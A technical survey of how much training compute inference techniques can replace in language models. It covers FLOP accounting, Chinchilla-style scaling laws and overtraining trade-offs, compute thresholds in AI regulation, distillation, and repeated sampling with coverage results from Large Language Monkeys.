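# How much training compute can inference techniques replace? Estimates across techniques

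## Training compute, inference compute and how one is priced in the other

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which a big model has hundreds of billions. In training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters a little after each batch to improve the predictions. In inference, someone uses the finished model, which writes an answer one token at a time while its parameters stay fixed. The developer uses the training compute once, whereas every new question requires more inference compute.

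Training a model and running it both consist of multiplications and additions, so both are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model. Inference compute is the number the finished model uses to produce one answer, including discarded attempts and any checking. To some extent, one can replace the other. A weaker model that gets more compute per answer can sometimes match a model that took ten or a hundred times as much compute to train. Since at least 2021, researchers have tried to measure how much training compute can be replaced this way, usually in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where each order is a factor of ten.

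### Counting the operations

For a model with N parameters, producing one token takes about 2N operations, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Reading a token of the question takes the same number. Training takes about 6N operations per token, with 2N for the forward pass, which produces the prediction, and about 4N for the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. A training run on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this accounting, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula to companies that have to estimate their training compute.

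In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Generating an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 70 billion × 1,000, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Training therefore used as much compute as about four billion answers. This ratio depends only on the number of training tokens and the length of the answer, because the size of the model cancels out.

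The formulas leave out the compute that a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, uses to compare each token with the ones before it. This compute grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term because it is small as long as the model's internal width is more than about a twelfth of the text length. Leaving it out rarely changes training estimates much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ by the detailed one. The omission could matter more for inference when a model reasons at great length before it answers. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, N has to be the number of active parameters, the ones that a given token uses.

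Some inference counts as training compute because it is used to make a model rather than to answer users. For example, if a developer has a model write 100 sample texts and trains a new model on the best ten, the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate all 100 towards the new model's training compute, provided that the texts are not publicly accessible.

### Loss, scaling laws and compute-optimal training

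The standard measure of prediction error in training is the loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5 per cent. Much of the theory uses loss because it is easy to measure and changes smoothly, but users care about the share of maths problems a model gets right, or the share of its programs that run.

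A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to model size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, across eight orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, whether the starting model is small or large. This kind of regularity makes it possible to express any other reduction in loss as the extra training compute that would achieve the same reduction.

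A developer with a fixed compute budget must divide it between model size and training data, since 6ND can be the same for a large model trained on little text and a small model trained on a lot. A compute-optimal model uses the division that gives the lowest loss for its training compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find this division. Using three methods to fit the results, they estimated that the optimal model size grows with compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so size and data should grow about equally, each roughly as the square root of compute. Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data for ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their estimate by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind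 model four times its size. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 for Gopher.

The recipe is about 20 tokens per parameter, which turns 6ND into 120N², so a model ten times larger needs a hundred times the compute. A compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and one with 10 billion needs 1.2 × 10²², which matches the table that Hoffmann and colleagues published. The replication attempt in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) disputes the confidence intervals around the original estimates, but the square-root rule remains the usual standard. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio of 20 only minimises loss for a given training budget. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model.

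### Five ways of making the exchange

Overtraining means training a model on more data than is compute-optimal for its size, so that a smaller model, which takes less compute to run, reaches the loss of a larger one. Repeated sampling means drawing many answers to the same question and choosing one by majority vote or with a verifier. A verifier is a test, a proof checker or another model that assesses whether an answer is correct. In tree search with a language model, a program builds answers step by step, scores the unfinished ones and extends those that look promising. Board-game search similarly explores thousands of continuations from a position before choosing a move. In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. A reasoning model has had further training, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), to do this well at length.

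Unlike the other four techniques, overtraining uses more training compute to save inference compute. Two unnamed language models in the Commission's guidelines illustrate the scale. One has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in the compute-optimal recipe. The other has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The smaller model took 1.7 times as much training compute as the larger one, but it uses about a sixth as much compute to generate each token.

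### Curves, rates, spans and gains

On a chart with training compute on the vertical axis and inference compute on the horizontal, both in orders of magnitude, each model used in a particular way is a point. An equal-performance curve joins the points that reach the same score on a task. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, has such curves at its core and limits the trade-off to a range between a minimum and a maximum amount of inference. The curve becomes vertical at the minimum, where more training no longer reduces the inference needed, and horizontal at the maximum, where more inference no longer makes up for less training, so it ends in the two arms of an L. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, plotted the benchmark scores of recent models this way and found rough L-shapes, though with limited data.

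The exchange rate is the slope of the usable part: how many orders of magnitude of extra inference compute it takes to save one order of training compute at equal performance. A low rate is a bargain. In the example that accompanies *GATE*, up to 100 times the inference is worth one order of training, a rate of 2. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, took from earlier work that one extra order of inference often helps as much as half an order to a whole order of training. That corresponds to a rate between 1 and 2, and Ord condensed it into a rule of thumb: effective orders of magnitude equal the orders of pre-training plus 0.7 times the orders of inference. (Pre-training is the main training run, before any later refinement.)

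The span is how far the exchange can go before the technique stops working. It has a length on each axis, so the table published by Epoch AI, a research institute, lists a technique's span in both training compute and inference compute. Epoch AI estimates that the usable range for the trade as a whole is often a few orders of magnitude. A technique can have a good rate but a short span. With a rate of 0.5 and a span of half an order of magnitude of training compute, a technique can cut training compute by at most a factor of about three, while less than doubling the inference compute per answer. A technique with a rate of 2 and a span of three orders is much less efficient at every step, but it can make a model perform like one with a thousand times its training compute, for a millionfold increase in inference compute. That increase might be worthwhile for a single very valuable question,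 but not for running a search engine.

The compute-equivalent gain expresses a technique's benefit as the multiple of training compute that would give the same improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it by scoring a model trained compute-optimally with compute C, then scoring a model with the same training compute and the technique added. C′ is the estimated training compute at which a compute-optimal model would reach the second, higher score without the technique. The gain is C′ divided by C.

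Estimating C′ is the hard part because it requires a reference curve, a measured relation between training compute and score that converts a rise in score into a factor of compute. These curves are flat, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in compute. On the loss curve of Kaplan and colleagues, a technique that lowers the loss by 5 per cent has a gain of about 2.8, and one that lowers it by 10 per cent has a gain of about 8. Measuring a 5 per cent improvement when the true figure is 10 per cent therefore underestimates the gain by a factor of about three. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often had no curve, so they mostly gave lower bounds. If a model with the technique beats a bigger model without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the bigger model's training compute to the smaller model's. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a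 technique as useful overall as five times the training compute, since more training tends to help with everything and a technique may help with only one kind of task.

A compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure how much extra inference compute a technique uses, which can be very large. Ord considers a user who multiplies inference compute by 100,000 for a few important tasks. At that factor, a 1,000-token answer from Chinchilla takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and 42,000 such answers use as much compute as the model's whole training run. Davidson and colleagues therefore list each technique's extra inference compute next to its gain, as a multiple of what the same model uses without the technique.

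### A worked example

That multiple compares the small model using the technique with the same model without it. Suppose a technique uses 30 times the tokens and has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. The alternative is a larger model trained with 10 times the compute, which also uses more compute per token. The small model with the technique therefore needs less than 30 times the inference compute of the larger model.

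The size of a compute-optimal model grows as the square root of its training compute. If one such model has 10 billion parameters, another trained with a tenth of the compute has √10, or about 3.2, times fewer parameters.

| | Large model | Small model | Small model with the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 3.2 billion | 3.2 billion |
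| Tokens per answer | 500 | 500 | 15,000 |
| Operations per answer | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 3.2 × 10¹² | 9.5 × 10¹³ |
| Score | reference | lower | equal to the large model |

Each answer uses about 9.5 times as much compute as the large model's, rather than 30 times. For a technique that multiplies tokens by m and has a gain of g, this ratio is m/√g, and the exchange rate is log m / log g − ½. Here the exchange rate is 1.48 − 0.5, or 0.98. The two accounting methods therefore differ by half an order of magnitude of inference compute for every order of magnitude of training compute, which is as large as many of the differences between published estimates.

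The √10 factor holds for compute-optimal models and needs checking for any others. If the large and small models had trained on the same amount of text, a tenth of the training compute would mean a tenth of the parameters. A technique that uses 30 times the tokens would then make the small model's answer take only three times the compute of a plain answer from the large one. The factor can also be smaller than √10. By Ruiloba Portilla's figures, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b, but both are mixture-of-experts models, with 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion active parameters. The smaller model therefore uses about 70% as much compute per token as the larger, and with the same technique its answers would take about 21 times the compute of the larger model's plain answers.

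Ruiloba Portilla's headline estimate compares tokens rather than operations. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with around 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that models trained with around 10²⁵ reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio of those two token counts is about 14, or 1.16 orders. If both groups were compute-optimal, the ratio in operations would be about 4.5, or two-thirds of an order. However, Ruiloba Portilla finds that recent models have far fewer parameters than the compute-optimal number, and the size of the adjustment can't be calculated without the models' parameter counts.

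### "As good as a model k times larger"

Many experiments report that a small model with some technique matches a model k times larger. Converting that result to training compute with the formula 6ND requires knowing how much data each model was trained on. If both models trained on the same number of tokens, the larger one used k times the compute. If the data grew in proportion to the model, as compute-optimal training requires, it used k² times the compute. A tenfold difference in size can therefore mean a tenfold or a hundredfold difference in training compute.

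Both cases occur in practice. Before 2022, most large language models were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens whatever their size, so k is about right for comparisons among them. It is also about right for some families of overtrained models. The Commission's guidelines include two models, of 600 million and 1.7 billion parameters, that were each trained on 36 trillion tokens. The larger has 2.8 times the parameters and took 2.8 times the compute, whereas squaring would have given 8 times. Squaring is correct along the compute-optimal series of Hoffmann and colleagues.

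Davidson and colleagues ran into the problem with Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On several benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which is 26 times larger, with 175 billion parameters. They counted GPT-3 as having only 20 times the training compute, which implies that the smaller model was trained on somewhat more text. If training data had grown in proportion to model size, the compute ratio would have been the square of 26, or about 680. When the token counts are known, it makes sense to compare the compute each model actually used, as they did.

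Even then the result is not quite a compute-equivalent gain, because the definition requires both models to be compute-optimal. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, so a better-balanced model could have matched it with less compute, and correcting for that lowers the gain below 20. The smaller model, with roughly 60 tokens per parameter, could also have reached its score with less compute, and correcting for that raises the gain again. When an experiment reports model sizes but no token counts, the best available conversion is a range from k to k².

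### What the numbers are for

Developers want exchange rates between training and inference compute for planning. In the worked example, the small model saves 1.1 × 10²² operations in training but uses an extra 8.5 × 10¹³ on every answer, so after about 130 million answers it has used more compute in total than the large one would have. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* generalises this reasoning. If r is the exchange rate, cutting training compute by 1 per cent requires r per cent more inference compute. Total compute is lowest when the saving equals the extra inference, which happens when training uses r times as much compute as inference over the life of the model. With a rate of 2 and a budget of 300 units, 200 should go to training and 100 to inference. One share would be more than ten times the other only if the rate were below 0.1 or above 10,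 and Epoch AI sees no evidence for rates that extreme.

A developer can apply the same logic before training starts. In an example from *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), a company plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to put 2 trillion tokens through it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead saves 17 per cent of total compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found, in experiments with models of up to 901 million parameters, that if a developer also knows it will draw many samples per question, the best model is smaller than the compute-optimal one and trained on more data.

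Forecasters need an exchange rate between training and inference compute to predict what a given stock of chips can do, since the same chips can train one strong model or run a weaker one with more inference compute. *GATE* includes this tradeoff in its projections, and Ord's rule of thumb expresses a model's abilities in terms of the training run that would have produced them. Cost complicates the conversion because, as Epoch AI observes, a company cannot spread inference costs over many users as it can training costs, but the price of reaching any fixed level of ability also falls quickly.

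The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. California's law of September 2025 applies to models above 10²⁶ and, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Neither threshold includes the compute that users later use for inference. Erben and colleagues defend the omission, arguing that the obligations fall on a model's developer, while the extra inference takes place downstream.

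Ord thinks this could break the whole approach. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute might perform like one trained with 10²⁷, yet stay well under either limit. The rule of thumb gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which is close to that. If both models were compute-optimal, an answer from the boosted one would take around 300 times as much compute as a plain answer from the model it imitates, which is too much for mass use but feasible for a few determined users. The example depends on inference continuing to substitute for training across three orders of magnitude of training compute, and Ord grants that many techniques plateau well before that. *Beyond Training* describes an emerging position in the literature that thresholds should remain as a first screen, with other rules covering inference.

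Ruiloba Portilla is less alarmed than Ord, having found that scores plateau for every half-year's models and that models with more training score higher at any given number of tokens. In the same data, newer models can use more tokens before their scores plateau on most benchmarks.

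## Overtraining small models

A compute-optimal model reaches its loss with the least possible training compute. Overtraining a smaller model to the same loss takes more training compute, but the model then uses less compute per answer.

The compute-optimal model is the one that reaches a given loss with the least training compute. Smaller models need more training compute to reach the same loss, but they use less compute per answer. Larger models trained on too little text, such as GPT-3 and Gopher, use more compute than the compute-optimal model both in training and per answer. Inference compute can therefore replace training compute only if the starting model is overtrained. Replacing that model with a larger, compute-optimal one with the same loss saves training compute but uses more compute per answer.

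### The loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the results of their training runs with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text.

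Their exponents were α = 0.339 and β = 0.285. *Chinchilla Scaling* recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that these values fit them poorly. The reason turned out to be mundane. The original fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and so stopped before it had found the best values. The corrected fit is

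L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

with a standard error of about 0.02 on each exponent. The original values imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the ratio of 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues actually used for Chinchilla. The corrected values imply about 20. For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or 1.97. Most of that is irreducible, and the two penalties are nearly equal.

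### The price of a smaller model

At the compute-optimal point, shifting a little compute between model size and data leaves the loss unchanged. With training compute of 6ND, this happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If the exponents are equal, the two penalties, A/N^α and B/D^β, are also equal. Setting both exponents to 0.34 makes the trade easy to work out and keeps the best number of tokens per parameter constant as compute grows. In general, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this number scales with compute to the power (α − β)/(α + β). In the corrected fit that power is only −0.025, so the simplification introduces little error.

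With each penalty written as p, the compute-optimal model has a loss of E + 2p. Making the model s times smaller raises the size penalty to p × s^0.34. To keep the loss the same, the data penalty must fall to p × (2 − s^0.34), which takes (2 − s^0.34)^(−1/0.34) times as many tokens. Training compute is multiplied by that factor divided by s, because each token passes through a smaller model.

For a model 3 times smaller, the size penalty rises by 45 per cent, so the data penalty has to fall by the same amount. That takes 5.9 times the tokens and about twice the training compute. A model 5 times smaller needs 46 times the tokens and about 9 times the compute. To match Chinchilla, the first model would need 23 billion parameters and 8.2 trillion tokens, and the second would need 14 billion parameters and 65 trillion tokens. When the model is s = 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times smaller, the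 size penalty alone equals 2p, so no amount of text is enough.

| Times smaller | Times the tokens | Times the training compute | Tokens per parameter | Exchange rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | infinite |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 100 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 350 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 15 | 3.8 | 1,200 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 46 | 9.2 | 4,600 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 215 | 36 | 26,000 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 3,500 | 510 | 500,000 | 0.03 |

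The exchange rate applies to a small step back towards the compute-optimal model. Close to the optimum, overtraining takes little extra compute. A model 1.4 times smaller than the optimum, trained on 40 tokens per parameter, needs only 4 per cent more training compute. Far from the optimum, overtraining further is hardly worthwhile. Going from 5 to 6 times smaller cuts the compute per answer by a sixth but nearly quadruples the training compute. In practice, the trade-off spans about one order of magnitude of training compute and 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute.

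### When the extra training pays

Total compute is lowest when the ratio of training compute to lifetime inference compute equals the exchange rate, so the table also shows how much use justifies a given model size. A model 3 times smaller is the best choice if its lifetime inference will use about 1.7 times its training compute, and a model 5 times smaller is best if inference will use more than 5 times its training compute.

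*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* solves the same problem numerically, using the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues. In its example, replacing a 13-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one raises training compute by about a sixth and cuts inference compute by nearly half. If expected use is 10 trillion tokens, training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data matches the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and saves 28 per cent of total compute. The saving is small when expected use is low. For the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of use, the best size is 6 billion parameters.

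Counting only operations understates the case for small models. Chips typically run at 40 to 60 per cent of their capacity in training, but at as little as 1 per cent when a model generates text, because it has to produce tokens one after another. With 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal model of 70 billion parameters takes only 1.3 per cent more operations than the model that minimises total compute, but costs 36 per cent more than the model that minimises cost.

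### Tests of the formula under heavy overtraining

Hoffmann and colleagues trained few models on more than 100 tokens per parameter, so their formula was an extrapolation for heavily overtrained models. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They fitted the formula, with equal exponents, to five small runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. From these they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7 per cent, though it took 300 times as much compute as the five runs together.

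Gadre and colleagues also found that loss falls with compute at the same rate whatever the ratio, so a given degree of overtraining multiplies the compute required by the same factor for small and large models. Ratios of 10, 40 and 80 gave results close to the optimum, consistent with the small increases in compute at the top of the table.

For a model of this kind, an error of only 0.7 per cent in the loss corresponds to 20 to 25 per cent of training compute on the corrected fit. Benchmark scores are harder to predict. Averaged over 17 tasks, the predicted error rate of the overtrained model was off by 3.6 per cent. For single tasks, predictions for the 6.9-billion-parameter model were off by as much as 82 per cent.

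*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* went further, with 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest reached 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others at most 1,000. Loss was still falling at the highest ratios. According to the paper, this does not support Harm de Vries's 2023 proposal that there is a critical model size, about 30 per cent of the compute-optimal one, below which no amount of text is enough. The simplified formula also conflicts with the proposal, since it implies that a model of that size would need only about 2.4 times as much training compute as the compute-optimal one.

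But a loss that keeps falling is weak evidence against a limit, because under the formula a small model's loss falls with every extra token without ever getting below E + A/N^α. On the corrected fit, the loss of a model with 150 million parameters falls by 0.10 between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, and unlimited text would lower it by only another 0.07. Refuting the limit would require a small model that matches a compute-optimal one more than about 7 times its size.

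The same experiments gave a reason to distrust the fitted exponents. Fitting only the runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter gave α = 0.08 and β = 0.13, while fitting all the runs gave α = 0.18 and β = 0.24. The first fit overestimated the gains from training on more text, and no version of the fit described the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well.

Part of the trouble is statistical, because if every run has the same number of tokens per parameter, the loss penalties for limited parameters and limited data shrink together and a fit can hardly tell them apart. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, trained about 1,900 small models to measure the effect. Fits to runs with varied ratios predicted new models better in 97.3 per cent of comparisons. Of 24 published experiments, 13 failed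 their test for a wide enough spread of ratios, though the experiment of Hoffmann and colleagues passed.

A good spread doesn't guarantee good predictions, though. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the data of Hoffmann and colleagues well when fitted to all of it, but predicts the high-compute runs poorly when fitted only to runs that used at most a fiftieth as much compute.

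Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, blame the formula itself. It treats size and data as independent, whereas they found that increasing both together lowers the loss more than the separate effects would suggest. Their version raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the original formula. Estimates of k were between 0.31 and 0.45 on two sets of runs, an existing one called Farseer and a new one trained for the paper. For the largest models held out from the new set, the new formula reduced the average error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent. On the original measurements of Hoffmann and colleagues, k was much closer to 1 and the new formula was no more accurate than the old one.

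### How the limit moves

For unequal exponents, the limit is (1 + α/β)^(1/α). It doesn't depend directly on the power k, because holding the loss fixed also fixes the sum inside the brackets. But adding k to the fit changes the exponents a lot. The table below applies the same derivation to each fit. One fit, from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), assumes equal exponents and uses runs on C4, a collection of web text.

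| Fit | α | β | Training compute, 3 times smaller | Training compute, 5 times smaller | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified case | 0.34 | 0.34 | 2.0× | 9.2× | 7.7 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.8× | 5.4× | 10 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.348 | 0.366 | 2.1× | 14× | 6.8 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 2.1× | 12× | 7.1 |
| *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, all runs | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.4× | 2.4× | 22 |
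| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1.5× | 3.1× | 16 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs, k = 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 2.1× | 16× | 6.5 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, k = 1 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.9× | 6.7× | 8.8 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, k = 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.63 | impossible | impossible | 2.9 |

Correcting Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents lowers the limit from about 10 to 6.8, and shifting either corrected exponent by one standard error gives a limit between 6.3 and 7.4. The choice of formula matters more. On Videau and colleagues' own runs, their version of the formula lowers the limit from 8.8 to 2.9 and raises the training compute needed to halve a model's size from 1.2 to 1.9 times the original amount.

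In most of the fits, a model 3 times smaller takes about 1.5 to 2 times the compute, and the experiments covered that degree of overtraining. The limits are much less certain because they describe training on unlimited text, and Videau and colleagues point out that none of their runs came close to the level where the loss stops falling. Several exponents are also published to only two digits, so the limits of 16 and 22 are rough.

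### Recent open-weight models

Developers of small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trained them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about 290 tokens per parameter and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) reports that SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is about 15,000 per parameter. The 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's guidelines has 60,000 tokens per parameter.

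The simplified formula gives an idea of what these developers paid for a smaller model.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Times smaller than a compute-optimal model with the same loss | Times its training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 290 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,900 | 4.3 | 5 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 15,000 | 5.7 | 23 |
| Unnamed 600M model | 60,000 | 6.4 | 74 |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond what the experiments tested at those sizes, and all four ignore differences in training text quality. By this estimate, Llama 3 8B performs like a compute-optimal model with about 35 billion parameters. Minimising total operations across training and inference would justify its size only if users ran about 170 trillion tokens through it. If generating tokens uses hardware fifty times less efficiently than training does, about 3 trillion generated tokens are enough to justify it.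 For the smallest models, memory probably matters more than compute, since a developer may need the model to fit on a phone or laptop.

### Fine-tuning after overtraining

The formulas predict the loss at the end of pre-training. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. Gadre and colleagues left open whether the benefits of overtraining remain after fine-tuning.

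Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested this on OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters and published intermediate versions from its training run. Before fine-tuning, versions trained on more text always performed better. After instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on several tests of reasoning and knowledge. It performed no better than a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of the training compute gave no improvement after instruction tuning.

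The decline began at roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues didn't see it in OLMo-7B trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the decline starts.

To find the cause, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on different amounts of text, then added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained on more text. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and beyond some amount of training text, the added damage outweighs the benefit of the extra text. Fine-tuning in smaller steps reduces the damage but can leave the model worse at the new task.

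Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the effect to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pre-training. Fine-tuning did little damage to SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, while its pre-training learning rate was constant, but did much more once the rate began to fall. This suggests that the number of tokens alone doesn't cause the damage, and that developers can avoid some of it by shortening or dropping the final reduction and by fine-tuning with the lowest learning rate that still works. Rofin and colleagues worked mostly with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and they describe their evidence for a causal link as correlational.

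The advice to overtrain may still hold after fine-tuning. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, which also accounts for repeated sampling, found that heavily overtrained models remained the better choice after supervised fine-tuning, although these models were all small. For larger models, the ratio of training text to parameters at which more text starts to hurt is unknown.

### Pruning and distillation

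A developer who already has a large model can make a cheaper one from it. In pruning, the developer removes the parameters that contribute least, then usually trains the model further to recover lost performance. In distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large teacher model assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities give the student more information per token than the text alone, which shows only the token that came next.

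Like overtraining, both methods use extra training compute to reduce the compute needed per answer, but the amount depends on whether the large model's training is counted. If the large model exists anyway, the small model requires only the extra training, plus the compute for running the teacher in the case of distillation. If the developer trains the large model only for this purpose, its whole training run counts too. A 2025 scaling law from Busbridge and colleagues, described by Videau and colleagues, predicts the student's loss from the teacher's loss, the student's size and the number of distillation tokens. A developer can use it to decide how to divide a compute budget between the two models. The law also accounts for a capacity gap, which means that a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student.

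Neither method clearly avoids the size limit. If A/N^α reflects how much a given number of parameters can represent, a better training signal lowers the data penalty but leaves the size penalty unchanged. It is also uncertain whether pruning combines well with overtraining. Springer and colleagues found that long training makes parameters more sensitive to random changes, but they left the effect of pruning to future work.

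## Repeated sampling and the choice among answers

Repeated sampling, unlike overtraining, leaves the model unchanged and uses extra inference compute to draw many answers to the same question. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of these answers is correct. Accuracy here means the share for which the submitted answer is correct. Accuracy equals coverage only if the system picks a correct answer whenever it has drawn one, and most of the limits on repeated sampling come from this selection step.

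### Coverage

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, 69 tries give a 50 per cent chance of at least one success and 230 give 90 per cent. Halving p roughly doubles the number of tries needed. If p = 0, no number of tries helps, but it is hard to distinguish zero from a very small probability by experiment. A model that has failed 10,000 times in a row might still have a success probability of about 0.0003 per try.

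The formula holds for a single problem. Applying it to the average success rate on a whole benchmark greatly overestimates coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows this with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of fairly hard maths questions. The model is right 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give coverage of 96 per cent. The actual figure is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems and solves many of the others easily.

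### Ten thousand tries per problem

The standard experiment is in *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct write 10,000 independent answers to each problem in four sets. MATH and the easier GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems, consist of maths questions with short final answers. MiniF2F requires proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and CodeContests has problems from programming competitions. A fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, involves fixing real bugs in open-source software. Each try there is a long session of reading and editing files, so they stopped at 250 tries and used a different model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

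Coverage rose smoothly with more tries on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9 per cent with one try to 56 per cent with 250. At the time, the best system making a single attempt solved 43 per cent. Some of the weakest models gained the most. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model went from 0.27 per cent to 57 per cent on MATH. But all eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, scored zero on CodeContests even after 10,000 tries, perhaps because their training text contained less code.

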